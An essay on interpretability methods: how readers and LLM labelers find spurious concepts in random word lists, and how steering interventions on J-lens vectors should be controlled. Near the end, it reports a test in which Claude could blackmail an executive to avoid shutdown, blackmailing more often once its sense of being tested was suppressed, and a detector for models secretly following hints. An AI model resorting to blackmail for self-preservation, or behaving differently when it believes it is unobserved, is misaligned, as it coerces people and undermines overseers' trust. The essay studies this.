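To accept such a theme, the reader has to ignore up to seven other words, which is easier than it sounds. *Neural Topic Modeling with Large Language Models in the Loop* (2024) even instructs a language model to name a topic that covers most of the words and then remove the irrelevant ones. In its example, the model answers "Higher Education" and discards *bank*, *vote*, *gordon*, *surrender* and *shameful*, which leaves *book*, *university*, *science*, *intellect* and *skepticism*. This may be a sensible way to tidy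 up a topic, but it cannot test whether the original list had one.

A label can be broad enough to fit every example. For one direction in Gemma-2, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a machine-written description that would match almost any newspaper article: "Mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events, particularly in various contexts."

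A reader who knows that the text is about spiders may need only one related word, instead of three, to confirm the expected theme. In the example above, a random list contains at least one word from a given theme with probability $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or 26%.

### What people have found in random material

Topic-model researchers had to deal with this problem long before anyone projected activations onto a vocabulary. A topic model sorts a collection of documents into themes, each represented by a ranking of words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) complained that most papers only displayed a few topics or asserted that they made sense. They proposed a test called word intrusion, which mixes a topic's five most probable words with an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Eight paid online workers saw the six words in random order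 and picked the one that didn't belong. Most people pick out *apple* at once from *dog*, *cat*, *horse*, *pig* and *cow*. If the words have no common theme, people guess, and on average one guess in six is right.

Because the workers never name a theme, a broad label can't make a bad list seem coherent, and every word that doesn't fit makes the intruder harder to find. One topic from *New York Times* articles consisted of *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight workers chose *taxis* as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's words. Someone asked to name the topic would probably have said "politics" and overlooked *taxis*.

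Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model. The kind that was usually best at predicting unseen documents produced the least coherent topics by this test. Workers found the intruder less often when the words had more dictionary senses (a correlation of −0.235). Their success had a correlation of only 0.109 with a standard measure of similarity between the words, which suggests that a similarity score is a poor substitute for human judgment.

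Word intrusion, in which a reader picks the word that doesn't belong, can be used on concept lists with two changes. The intruder should match the other tokens in script, capitalisation and frequency, since anyone can spot an English word among Korean ones. Random directions also need testing, because readers can find the intruder in a random direction's list more often than the one in six expected by chance. If three of the five top tokens are neighbours in the vocabulary, a reader can rule those out and guess among the remaining three words, and will be right one time in three.

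Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the first well-known comparison with random directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which studied image classifiers, including one for handwritten digits. Other researchers had interpreted single units by collecting the images that activated them most. Szegedy's group did the same for random directions in activation space and found that the images for each direction seemed just as closely related to one another. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

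They judged the images by eye and reported no blind count, and some of their captions are quite flexible. They describe one unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". With an "or" in the label, twice as many images fit. The images in a row do look alike, but this would be expected from a trained network, because it puts similar images close together and the images that score highest along any direction tend to lie close together. So the experiment is good evidence against treating units as special, but it doesn't measure how often people see patterns in noise.

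In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) added the missing condition. They started with neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences were about historical events and often began with a date, while the top sentences from novels described people handling documents and business cards. Each set looked consistent, so a researcher with only one of these collections would have been confident about the neuron's meaning.

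To see how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random draws from the collection. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether it contained top sentences or random draws. A pattern had to cover at least three sentences.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
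|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The 14% figure understates how often a single reader would report a pattern in a random set. Both annotators reported a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and only one did in another 11, so 19 of the 58 judgments (33%) were reports of a pattern. Two independent readers who each reported patterns at that rate would both do so in about 11% of sets, which is close to the 14% observed. The annotators therefore agreed on random sets only slightly more often than chance predicts. Most published concept lists have one reader, so the appropriate baseline for them is 33%.

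The annotators also found patterns at different rates. One recorded 23 patterns in 24 directions, and another recorded 23 in 40. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the patterns may come from an annotator's overactive imagination.

Most of the illusion has another source, however, because readers found patterns far more often in the top sentences for random directions than in randomly chosen sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the top sentences for any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood, and the four text collections occupy different regions of the space. The same effect puts related tokens on a random vector's concept list. The readers were right that the sentences had something in common, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the direction represented it.

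Some directions kept part of their meaning across collections. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the neuron's direction in all four collections. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show a steady trend in a single collection, and hardly any would in all four.

A concept list depends less on the choice of texts, because the vocabulary stays the same. But the Jacobian lens averages its derivatives over a particular set of prompts. To test whether readers would still assign the same labels, researchers could refit the lens on a different kind of text, such as fiction or computer code, and give the new lists to readers who haven't seen the old ones.

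### How automated labelers work

An automated labeler is a language model that names the concept that a list or a set of examples shares. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in 2023, and it includes a useful safeguard: another model has to predict something new from the label. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to directions in small Pythia models as follows:

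1. They measured how active a direction was on each token of 50,000 text fragments, and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They showed GPT-4 five fragments from the twenty with the highest activity and asked when the direction becomes active.
3. They gave this explanation to GPT-3.5, which had to predict the activity on every token of ten other fragments, five with high activity and five chosen at random.
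4. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

The prediction step gives broad labels low scores. GPT-4 labelled one learned direction "actions performed by a subject or object", which scored −0.11. The label for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55. A person might well have accepted both labels.

Cunningham and colleagues also ran the procedure on random directions. With 150 directions per method, the autoencoder's directions scored much higher than random ones in the early layers, but the gap shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. Individual coordinates of the residual stream scored no better than random directions. These are old results on very small models, but the design is still right because the labeler had the same chance to find a concept in random directions as in learned ones.

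Concept lists need a different held-out test because the labeler sees tokens instead of text fragments. In their 2025 work on output-centric descriptions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues projected directions onto the vocabulary and had GPT-4o mini describe each direction from its 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. For the input test, another model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the direction and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. For the output test, they amplified the direction while the model wrote text. A judge then saw this text alongside texts from two randomly chosen directions and had to pick the one that matched the description.

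On directions from Gemma-2's residual stream, the judge chose correctly for 56.5% of the descriptions made from projected tokens and 49.2% of those made from activating texts. Guessing would give 33.3%. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the text, it recognised the text for about 35% of the projected-token descriptions, or (0.565 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333). So the projected tokens contain information about what the direction does, but there is a fair chance that a description that passes did so by luck.

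The input test has a higher null value. For neurons in Llama 3.1, 71.2% of the descriptions from projected tokens passed, but an irrelevant description would pass about half the time because the test only checks which of two averages is higher. The null value is lower for sparse directions that stay at zero on all ten sentences, because the averages tie and the description fails. Testing each description on a different, randomly chosen direction would give the right null value for each type of direction.

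A description that passes both tests isn't necessarily the only possible one. For 100 directions whose descriptions had passed, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the description based on activating texts with the one based on projected tokens. In 13% of cases, the two had no clear relation. The description about locations, organisations and events belongs to one of these cases, and its counterpart from projected tokens is about self-reflection and purpose.

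Some scores don't test the label against the model. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a direction inserted into that model's activations. Its main score measures agreement with reference descriptions from an existing database, which the paper states isn't the same as correctness. If some references name concepts that the directions don't represent, a labeler can score well by learning to repeat those errors. Inserting random directions would be an easy way to measure how readily it describes concepts that aren't there.

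### Language models as readers of noise

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a false-alarm rate for automated labelers on concept lists from random directions. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of noise. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, for instance, Heap and colleagues found high labeler scores for networks with random weights.

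For *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025), Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues gave five language models short series of whole numbers and asked each model to explain the regularity in one sentence. Of the 724 series, 100 were random. On average, the models called a random series random 12.8% of the time. Counting answers that gave a rule that did fit the numbers, 26.8% were acceptable, so nearly three quarters described a pattern that wasn't there. Some answers cited atomic numbers, football players, tarot cards or telephone country codes.

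The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt that allowed the answer "random", and the models gave this answer for 75.8% of the random series. The models explained the regular series just as well as before. The option didn't help every model equally; Gemini 2.5 Flash only went from 17% to 30%. One model, o3, also graded all the answers. It accepted just 52 of its own 100 original answers about random series, so it could evidently recognise many of its mistakes when asked to check them.

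The grades therefore depend on a fallible judge, and the experiment used number series rather than word lists. Even the newest of these models date from spring 2025. But the prompt "What concept do these words share?" has the same fault as the original prompt in this experiment, because it presupposes that the words share a concept.

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared nine models, up to GPT-5.2, with 100 people per task. In one task, readers rated how strongly two events in an ambiguous story were connected, from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their ratings, but the ratings stayed 11% above the human average.

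In another task, two groups had equal proportions of good and bad behaviour, but one appeared in 26 statements and the other in 13. People chose a teammate from the smaller group 46% of the time and the models 15%. Preferring the larger group is partly defensible, because someone who starts out considering every proportion equally likely should estimate 68% good behaviour for the larger group and 67% for the smaller, which has less evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, since four of the models still mostly chose the larger group when its record was slightly worse. Mai and colleagues discarded answers that refused to choose, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would have said there was no difference.

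Topic-model researchers also use language models to rate word lists, but their prompts differ in important ways. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) describes the words as "representing a topic" and asks for a rating from 1 to 3. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 5 and defines zero as completely unrelated words, which gives the model a clear way to reject the list. But even an accurate rating gives little information about what the words mean. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 gave the top rating to four topics that people interpreted in different ways.

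### A blind protocol

A study can measure its readers' false alarms while they label the real lists:

1. Take one list per prompt, and draw an equal number of null lists from matched random directions through the same lens at the same layer. Add some lists with shuffled token names, and some with a known theme, such as six animals among ten words.
2. Merge spelling variants such as *limit*, *Limit* and *limits* in every list. Show only the odd-numbered ranks and keep the even-numbered ones back.
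3. Mix all the lists, and hide the prompt, the layer and the source. Use a new conversation for each list if the reader is a language model.
4. Say that some lists are random, but not how many. Ask for one concept or the answer "no concept", and for the words that fit.
5. Store the labels before anyone scores them or finds out which lists are real. A label may not repeat a word from its list.
6. Give each label to a second reader, together with the held-back words of its own list and of three others from the same source and layer. The second reader has to pick the right one.
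7. Report the false-alarm rate of each reader, and the number of lists behind it.

The shuffled lists contain no structure except by coincidence, so they measure how often a reader invents a theme. The random directions measure how often a reader reports a theme when neighbouring tokens also make one easier to see. The lists with a known theme detect readers who avoid false alarms by answering "no concept" to everything.

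Readers may be able to tell which lists are null if those lists look different, for example because they contain more fragments. A second model can check for this. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) used a suitable design to test whether autoencoder directions that change from one training run to the next can be identified from their descriptions. GPT-5 saw only the descriptions. It was given 50 examples from each class, marked 0 or 1, and then classified 50 new ones from each without being told what the classes meant. In a concept-list study, the classes would be real and null, and the model would see the lists before anyone had labelled them. With 100 test lists, 59 or more correct answers would be unlikely by chance. If the model scores that high, the researcher should find out whether it is using meaning or something superficial such as word length.

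Hiding the prompt prevents readers from looking for its theme, but it also prevents them from judging whether a list fits its text. Chang and colleagues tested this kind of fit separately from word intrusion. They showed workers the title and opening of a document with four word lists, three of which were the document's main topics and one an intruder. For concept lists, readers could see a prompt and four lists, one from that prompt and three from others, and choose the list that belongs.

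Researchers can also measure how much the prompt influences readers by showing the same null list to two groups, one with a prompt about sharks and the other with a prompt about taxes. If the first group reports sea animals and the second reports money, the words on the list can't be the reason for the difference.

### From false alarms to a share of real lists

Suppose readers name a concept in 80% of the real lists and 45% of the null lists. Subtracting the two gives 35%, but this is not the share of real lists that carry structure. Let $s$ be that share, $h$ the rate at which readers name a concept when there is structure, and $f$ the false-alarm rate. If real lists without structure behave like null lists, the overall rate $R$ is

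$$R = s\,h + (1-s)\,f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{R-f}{h-f} \ge \frac{R-f}{1-f}$$

The inequality holds because $h$ can't exceed 1. In this example,

$$s \ge \frac{0.80 - 0.45}{1 - 0.45} = 0.64$$

At least 64% of the real lists therefore have structure. If the readers missed a tenth of the structured lists, $h$ would be 0.9 and the share would be 78%. The lists with a known theme give a rough estimate of $h$, but the estimate will be too high if those lists are easier than the real ones.

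At least 80% (0.64/0.80) of the lists for which readers named a concept have structure. The calculation doesn't show which lists these are, so any single list might still be a false alarm. It also doesn't show whether readers chose the right labels for the structured lists.

With 100 real and 100 null lists, the 64% has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the data would be compatible with anything from about 48% to 80%. With 20 lists of each kind, the standard error would be about 18 points, which is too large to conclude much from the result.

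The result also depends on the choice of null lists. Readers may find themes more often in real lists without structure if those lists contain more common words than the null lists do. If the false-alarm rate for such lists were 60%, the minimum share would fall from 64% to 50%. In the BERT experiment, at least (0.80 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.14), or 77%, of the neurons' sets carried structure when measured against random sentences, but the neurons had no advantage over random directions.

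### Patterns that are real but trivial

A labeler that finds a concept in null material isn't necessarily mistaken. Ten random sentences from a collection with many articles about wars may well include three about wars. Bolukbasi and colleagues interpret their 14% partly as a sign that their text collections favour certain topics. Similarly, in Heap and colleagues' random networks, many labels were accurate because the direction responded to a single token wherever it occurred, so a label such as "the word *Stark*" describes a real regularity.

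The second reader in the protocol can separate these cases from imaginary ones. Suppose the first reader labels 45 of 100 null lists, and the second reader matches 24 of those labels to the right held-back words out of four options. Guessing would give about 11 correct matches. With the same correction as before, (24/45 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.38, so about 17 of the 45 labels describe something that is really in the list and the other 28 are probably pareidolia. A better prompt or more careful readers can reduce the imaginary patterns but can't remove real patterns from a random direction's list, because those come from the vocabulary or the lens.

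A researcher can test whether a pattern is trivial by comparing the label with a mechanical rule, such as whether the listed tokens share a sequence of letters, a script, a capital letter or a leading space. If the rule picks out the held-back tokens as well as the label does, the label adds nothing to it. Translations and synonyms are a stricter test, because *araignée* shares a meaning with *spider* but few of its letters. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing descriptions in a structured language with separate elements for linguistic and semantic patterns, which would make it easier to see which kind of pattern a label describes.

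If the direction responds to text, the researcher can hold the token fixed and vary the context. Cunningham and colleagues found several directions that were active on apostrophes, including one that responded to those in words like "I'll" and another to those in words like "don't". The label "apostrophes" would predict well when either direction is active in ordinary text, because most tokens there aren't apostrophes. In a test set made up only of apostrophes, only a label that mentions the context would help.

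In one experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the tokens themselves seem to have mattered more than the concept. They took autoencoder directions that were never active on a large collection of text, and used the projected tokens and their descriptions to write prompts that might activate those directions. They succeeded for 62% of the directions in the residual stream and 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. But 73% of the successes came from a prompt with a start marker and one token from the list, and only 12% from a sentence a language model wrote from the description. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they tried 1,450 token sequences and only 150 sentences per direction. Repeating the test with the same numbers of random tokens and of sentences written for other directions would show how much the token list and the description each contributed.

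## Testing whether a listed concept changes the output more than a matched random direction

A concept list can outperform random directions, shuffled names and untrained networks, and blind readers can agree on its theme, even when the model doesn't use the concept, because those tests don't show whether later layers use the vector. For example, the model didn't rely on the *Spanish* in its lists when it continued the Spanish passage.

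Testing whether a listed concept changes the output more than a matched random direction requires an intervention. The results are harder to interpret for the J-lens because it derives its vectors from effects on the output.

### Why a J-lens vector should move the output anyway

Suppose a researcher adds a small change $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$. Averaged over texts and later positions, and leaving out the final normalisation, the score of token $t$ changes by about

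$$u_t^\top J_\ell\,\delta = v_t \cdot \delta$$

If $\delta$ has length $\varepsilon$ and points along $v_t$, the score rises by $\varepsilon|v_t|$. If $\delta$ points in a uniformly random direction, the change in score has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon|v_t|/\sqrt{d}$. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the J-lens vector for *rugby* should therefore raise the score of "rugby" about 64 times as much as a typical random change of the same length. This follows from the definition of the vector, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expect some such relationship for this reason.

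The prediction holds only for small changes and on average, so an experiment can still fail. But if a J-lens vector is better than a random direction at making the model say "rugby", that mostly confirms that the average applies to this prompt. An effect on something other than the word itself, such as the number of legs the model gives for an animal, is more informative.

### A matched intervention

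A researcher can add a concept's direction to the activation, remove the activation's component along it, or swap one concept for another. For a swap, Gurnee and colleagues fit the activation with the J-lens vectors of the two concepts, $s$ and $t$, and exchange the coordinates $c_s$ and $c_t$. The resulting change is

$$h_{\text{new}} - h = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

The swap doesn't change the part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors. If the coordinates along $v_s$ and $v_t$ are 5 and 1, the swap adds $4(v_t - v_s)$. If they are 1.5 and 1, it adds only an eighth as much. A swap can therefore fail because the original concept was barely present. The controls have to match the length of the swap's change at each prompt, layer and position.

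A full test has six steps:

1. Choose prompts that the model answers correctly and that require a concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. Write down the answer that each change should produce.
2. Add, remove or swap the concept's direction, and record the length of the change.
3. Make changes of the same length in random directions, drawn with the covariance of real activations if possible.
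4. Repeat with other concepts from the same category. If *spider* becomes *ant*, the answer should be 6, and if it becomes *crab*, 10.
5. Repeat with the part of the concept's vector that lies outside the dictionary.
6. Apply every change to a second task that shouldn't depend on the concept.

How useful random directions are as a control depends on the outcome being measured. A random change will almost never turn an answer of 8 into exactly 6, so showing that a concept swap does this more often proves little. Gurnee and colleagues describe no random-direction condition for their swaps, and other concepts from the same category are a better control for this outcome. Random changes are still useful for measuring how easily a disturbance of that size changes the answer from 8 to something else. They are essential when the outcome is a loss of accuracy, because any large enough disturbance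 can cause one.

The second task guards against the same problem. In the Spanish experiment, this task was to continue the passage. The swap changed the answer from "Hola" to "Bonjour" when the question was how to say hello, but the continuation stayed in Spanish. This selectivity makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the changed answers. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, emphasise the selectivity because it matches their theory of conscious access in the brain.

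### What the swaps changed

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They swapped the chosen item for another from the same category that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. They then repeated the swap with the concept vectors described earlier, using either the part that 16 J-lens vectors could rebuild or the remainder. All the changes had the same length.

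A second experiment used 90 two-step questions, each with an unstated intermediate answer, such as China. The researchers estimated a vector for each intermediate answer by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracting the average over all intermediate answers. They split this vector the same way, using 25 J-lens vectors.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers when naming an item | New answer ranked first in two-step questions |
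|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the estimated vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The remainder's low score in the naming experiment is close to what the definition predicts, because a least-squares fit leaves a remainder perpendicular to the vectors it used. If the vector for *rugby* is one of the 16, then $v_t \cdot \delta$ is zero for the remainder, and adding the remainder shouldn't make the model output "rugby". The drop to 0% is even less surprising, because the researchers held the coordinates fixed at every layer. In the last few layers, a J-lens vector is nearly the same as the token's row of the unembedding matrix, so fixing its coordinate comes close to fixing the word's score.

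In the naming experiment, the J-space part holds only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. To match the two parts' lengths, the researchers had to enlarge it nearly four times as much as the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore compare the parts' effects at equal length, not how much each contributes when the model runs normally.

The two-step results are better evidence because the answer is a different word from the concept. They also show that the remainder matters more than the naming experiment suggests, since swapping it changed the answer in 28% of cases. Gurnee and colleagues argue that later layers use the remainder to rebuild the concept in the J-space. The rate fell to 6% when they held the intermediate concept's coordinates fixed, which supports this explanation because fixing those coordinates doesn't directly prevent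 the model from giving the new answer. A useful extra control would hold the same number of unrelated J-lens coordinates fixed. If this also lowered the 28% rate, some of the drop would come from holding coordinates fixed, regardless of which ones.

### The same swap with different questions

If the model uses a concept, changing that concept should have different effects depending on the question. Gurnee and colleagues swapped *France* for *China* in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's answer each time. A vector that merely resembled "Beijing" couldn't explain the answers about language and continent.

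Across countries, months, animals and number words, the new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, success ranged from 42 of 48 trials for countries to 0 of 48 for number words. Number words were also the most weakly present in the activations before the swap, so the changes may have been too small. They suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or that its representations of them don't align with the J-lens vectors.

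Larger numbers gave a clearer result in one arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Swapping the intermediate 42 for 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Swapping the earlier intermediate, 21, for 63 made it more likely to answer 133, which is what the remaining steps give (63 × 2 + 7). Swapping either input, 4 or 17, had almost no effect, which suggests that the first addition happens outside the J-space.

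In the most convincing experiment, the researchers wrote 63 sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model either to name the country or to name one that the sentence did *not* describe. The definition predicts that removing the *France* vector will make "France" less likely, and in the late middle layers it did, for both questions. In the early middle layers, removing it hardly affected answers to the first question but had the opposite effect on the second, making the model about five times as likely to answer "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. An equally large change along another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. Avoiding the answer "France" evidently depended on the early representation of France.

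### Removing many concepts at once

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, leaving out any of the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid simply blocking its answer. Removing the vectors over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

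The paper charts a random-direction control for the middle of three layer ranges but gives no number for it in the text. How strict the control is depends on how the researchers chose the directions. In 4,096 dimensions, ten uniformly random directions contain on average 10/4,096, or 0.24%, of an activation's squared length. By the earlier formula for random dictionaries, the ten best-fitting of 100,000 random vectors contain about 3.7%, so removing them makes a change about four times as long. A fair control would use the ten best-fitting directions from a rotated dictionary, or match the length of the change directly.

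The researchers did match the length of the control changes in another experiment, which measured how often models used the language of feelings and sensations to describe their own experience. Removing the J-space contents greatly reduced such language in three Claude models, while the matched changes left it near its usual level. For some of these controls, the researchers built dictionaries from activations on unrelated text or from autoencoder directions, then reduced the activation along the one or ten best-aligned entries at each position. Choosing the best-aligned entries gives these controls much the same selection advantage as the J-lens dictionary has.

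### Removing the attention heads

The paper also tests the attention heads that seem to copy J-lens vectors between positions, which the researchers selected as described earlier. They set the output of these heads to zero and compared the result with removing equal numbers of random heads from the same layers, using five random sets:

| Measurement | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
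|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the likeliest next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 before removal) | 0.09 | Slightly above 0.54 |

For the last row, the researchers added a J-lens vector, such as the one for *lightning*, while the model read a prompt saying that someone might have implanted a thought. They then asked the model what it noticed. The fall from 0.54 to 0.09 is hard to attribute to general damage, since removing random heads didn't lower the rate.

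Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the other two rows that the selected heads affect the contents of the J-space rather than acting directly on the output. The comparison with random heads gives less support for this. Removing the selected heads displaced 2.4 times as many top tokens as removing random heads did (33% compared with 14%) and changed 2.5 times as many next-token predictions, so the two effects were about equally large relative to the random baseline.

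The random heads match the selected ones in number and layer, but probably not in the size of their outputs. Heads were selected partly for how strongly they amplify J-lens vectors, so removing them may remove more output than removing random heads. Removing the heads selected for the rotated dictionary would be a stricter control. With five random sets, $p$ as calculated by the earlier formula can't be lower than 1/6, however large the difference.

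### The capital of the country that makes champagne

Two-step questions have a weakness, because the intermediate and the answer are often related words. Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited him to write. His prompt is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might first infer France and then look up its capital. If so, swapping *France* for *Italy* should make it answer "Rome".

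But the swap could also work because *Italy* resembles *Rome*. Suppose all four J-lens vectors have length 1, each country has a cosine of 0.4 with its own capital, and every other pair has a cosine of 0.1. Adding $v_{\text{Italy}} - v_{\text{France}}$ raises the score of "Rome" by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and lowers the score of "Paris" by 0.3, so the gap between the two scores shifts by 0.6. Adding $v_{\text{Rome}} - v_{\text{Paris}}$, a change of the same length, shifts the gap by 1.8. If similarity were the whole explanation, swapping the answer would always work better than swapping the country, because a word resembles itself more than any other word.

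The model might instead combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city and arrive at Paris directly, without inferring the country as a separate step. *France* and *Paris* would then both contain Frenchness, so swapping either should work about equally well in the same layers.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. In some layers, therefore, changing the country redirects the answer more effectively than changing the capital does. Nanda concludes that this counts against both alternatives.

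The two swaps may change the activation by different amounts, which complicates the comparison. Before the model has worked out "Paris", its activation may contain hardly more *Paris* than *Rome*, so exchanging their coordinates would change almost nothing. The answer swap could then fail even if those layers were sensitive to capitals. The timing would still suggest that France appears before Paris, which is hard to explain by their shared association with France. Repeating the comparison with changes of equal length would show whether the layers also respond more strongly to the country than to the capital.

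Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to reproduce the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts instead of 1,000. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on which item the model named, and the multilingual experiment worked for both reading and swapping concepts. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda says may be due to experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities.

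On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer consistently worked better, as similarity alone would predict. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained too many pairs like France and Paris. That may be right, but the evidence against the similarity explanation comes from Claude and has not yet been reproduced in Qwen. Questions whose answer is unlike the intermediate, such as the number of legs on a spider, would be a better test. Nanda still considers the paper's core claims replicated and its evidence for intermediate concepts compelling.

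The group also found Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in Qwen's lists for ambiguous sentences. Steering the model away from these tokens made it more likely to miss a pun or wordplay. For each vector, the researchers used the greatest strength at which the output stayed coherent. This matches the changes by how much they disrupt the output instead of by their length, a reasonable alternative when some directions disrupt the model more than others. The result is preliminary because the researchers had chosen the six prompts for containing these tokens, and removing the vectors without steering had little effect.

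### When the model reads its own words

Nanda trusts interventions less when the model writes a long answer, because suppressing a word can affect everything that comes after it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude played an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The researchers removed the J-lens vectors for 28 tokens such as *fake*, *fictional* and *simulation*. The share of responses describing the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

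These numbers could mean that the model used a silent belief that it was in a test. They could also reflect a change in what the model wrote, because the removal made it harder to write "this is a test", and the model can't be influenced by rereading words it never wrote. Nanda thinks some of the effect is probably real, since there was no blackmail even in the responses that never mentioned a test. Removing equally active vectors for 28 unrelated words would control for general disruption. The researcher could separate the effect of the silent belief from that of the written one by having the model choose an action before it writes any reasoning.

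Nanda expects many false positives when people read the lists, both from errors in the lens and from misinterpretation, and recommends using the J-lens more to suggest hypotheses than to confirm them. A failed intervention is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept, because a J-lens vector only approximates the model's direction for that concept. Removing that vector may leave much of the concept in place, and a stronger intervention to compensate also magnifies the approximation error.

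A commenter on the review reported a test of false positives on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the analysis fixed in advance. The test used J-lens readings to detect whether the model had secretly followed a hint. On control texts without a hint, the detector scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. If guessing gives 0.5, this interval excludes chance, although the commenter describes the score as chance. On new texts that contained hidden behaviour, the detector scored 0.746. A simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690, and the difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set beforehand.
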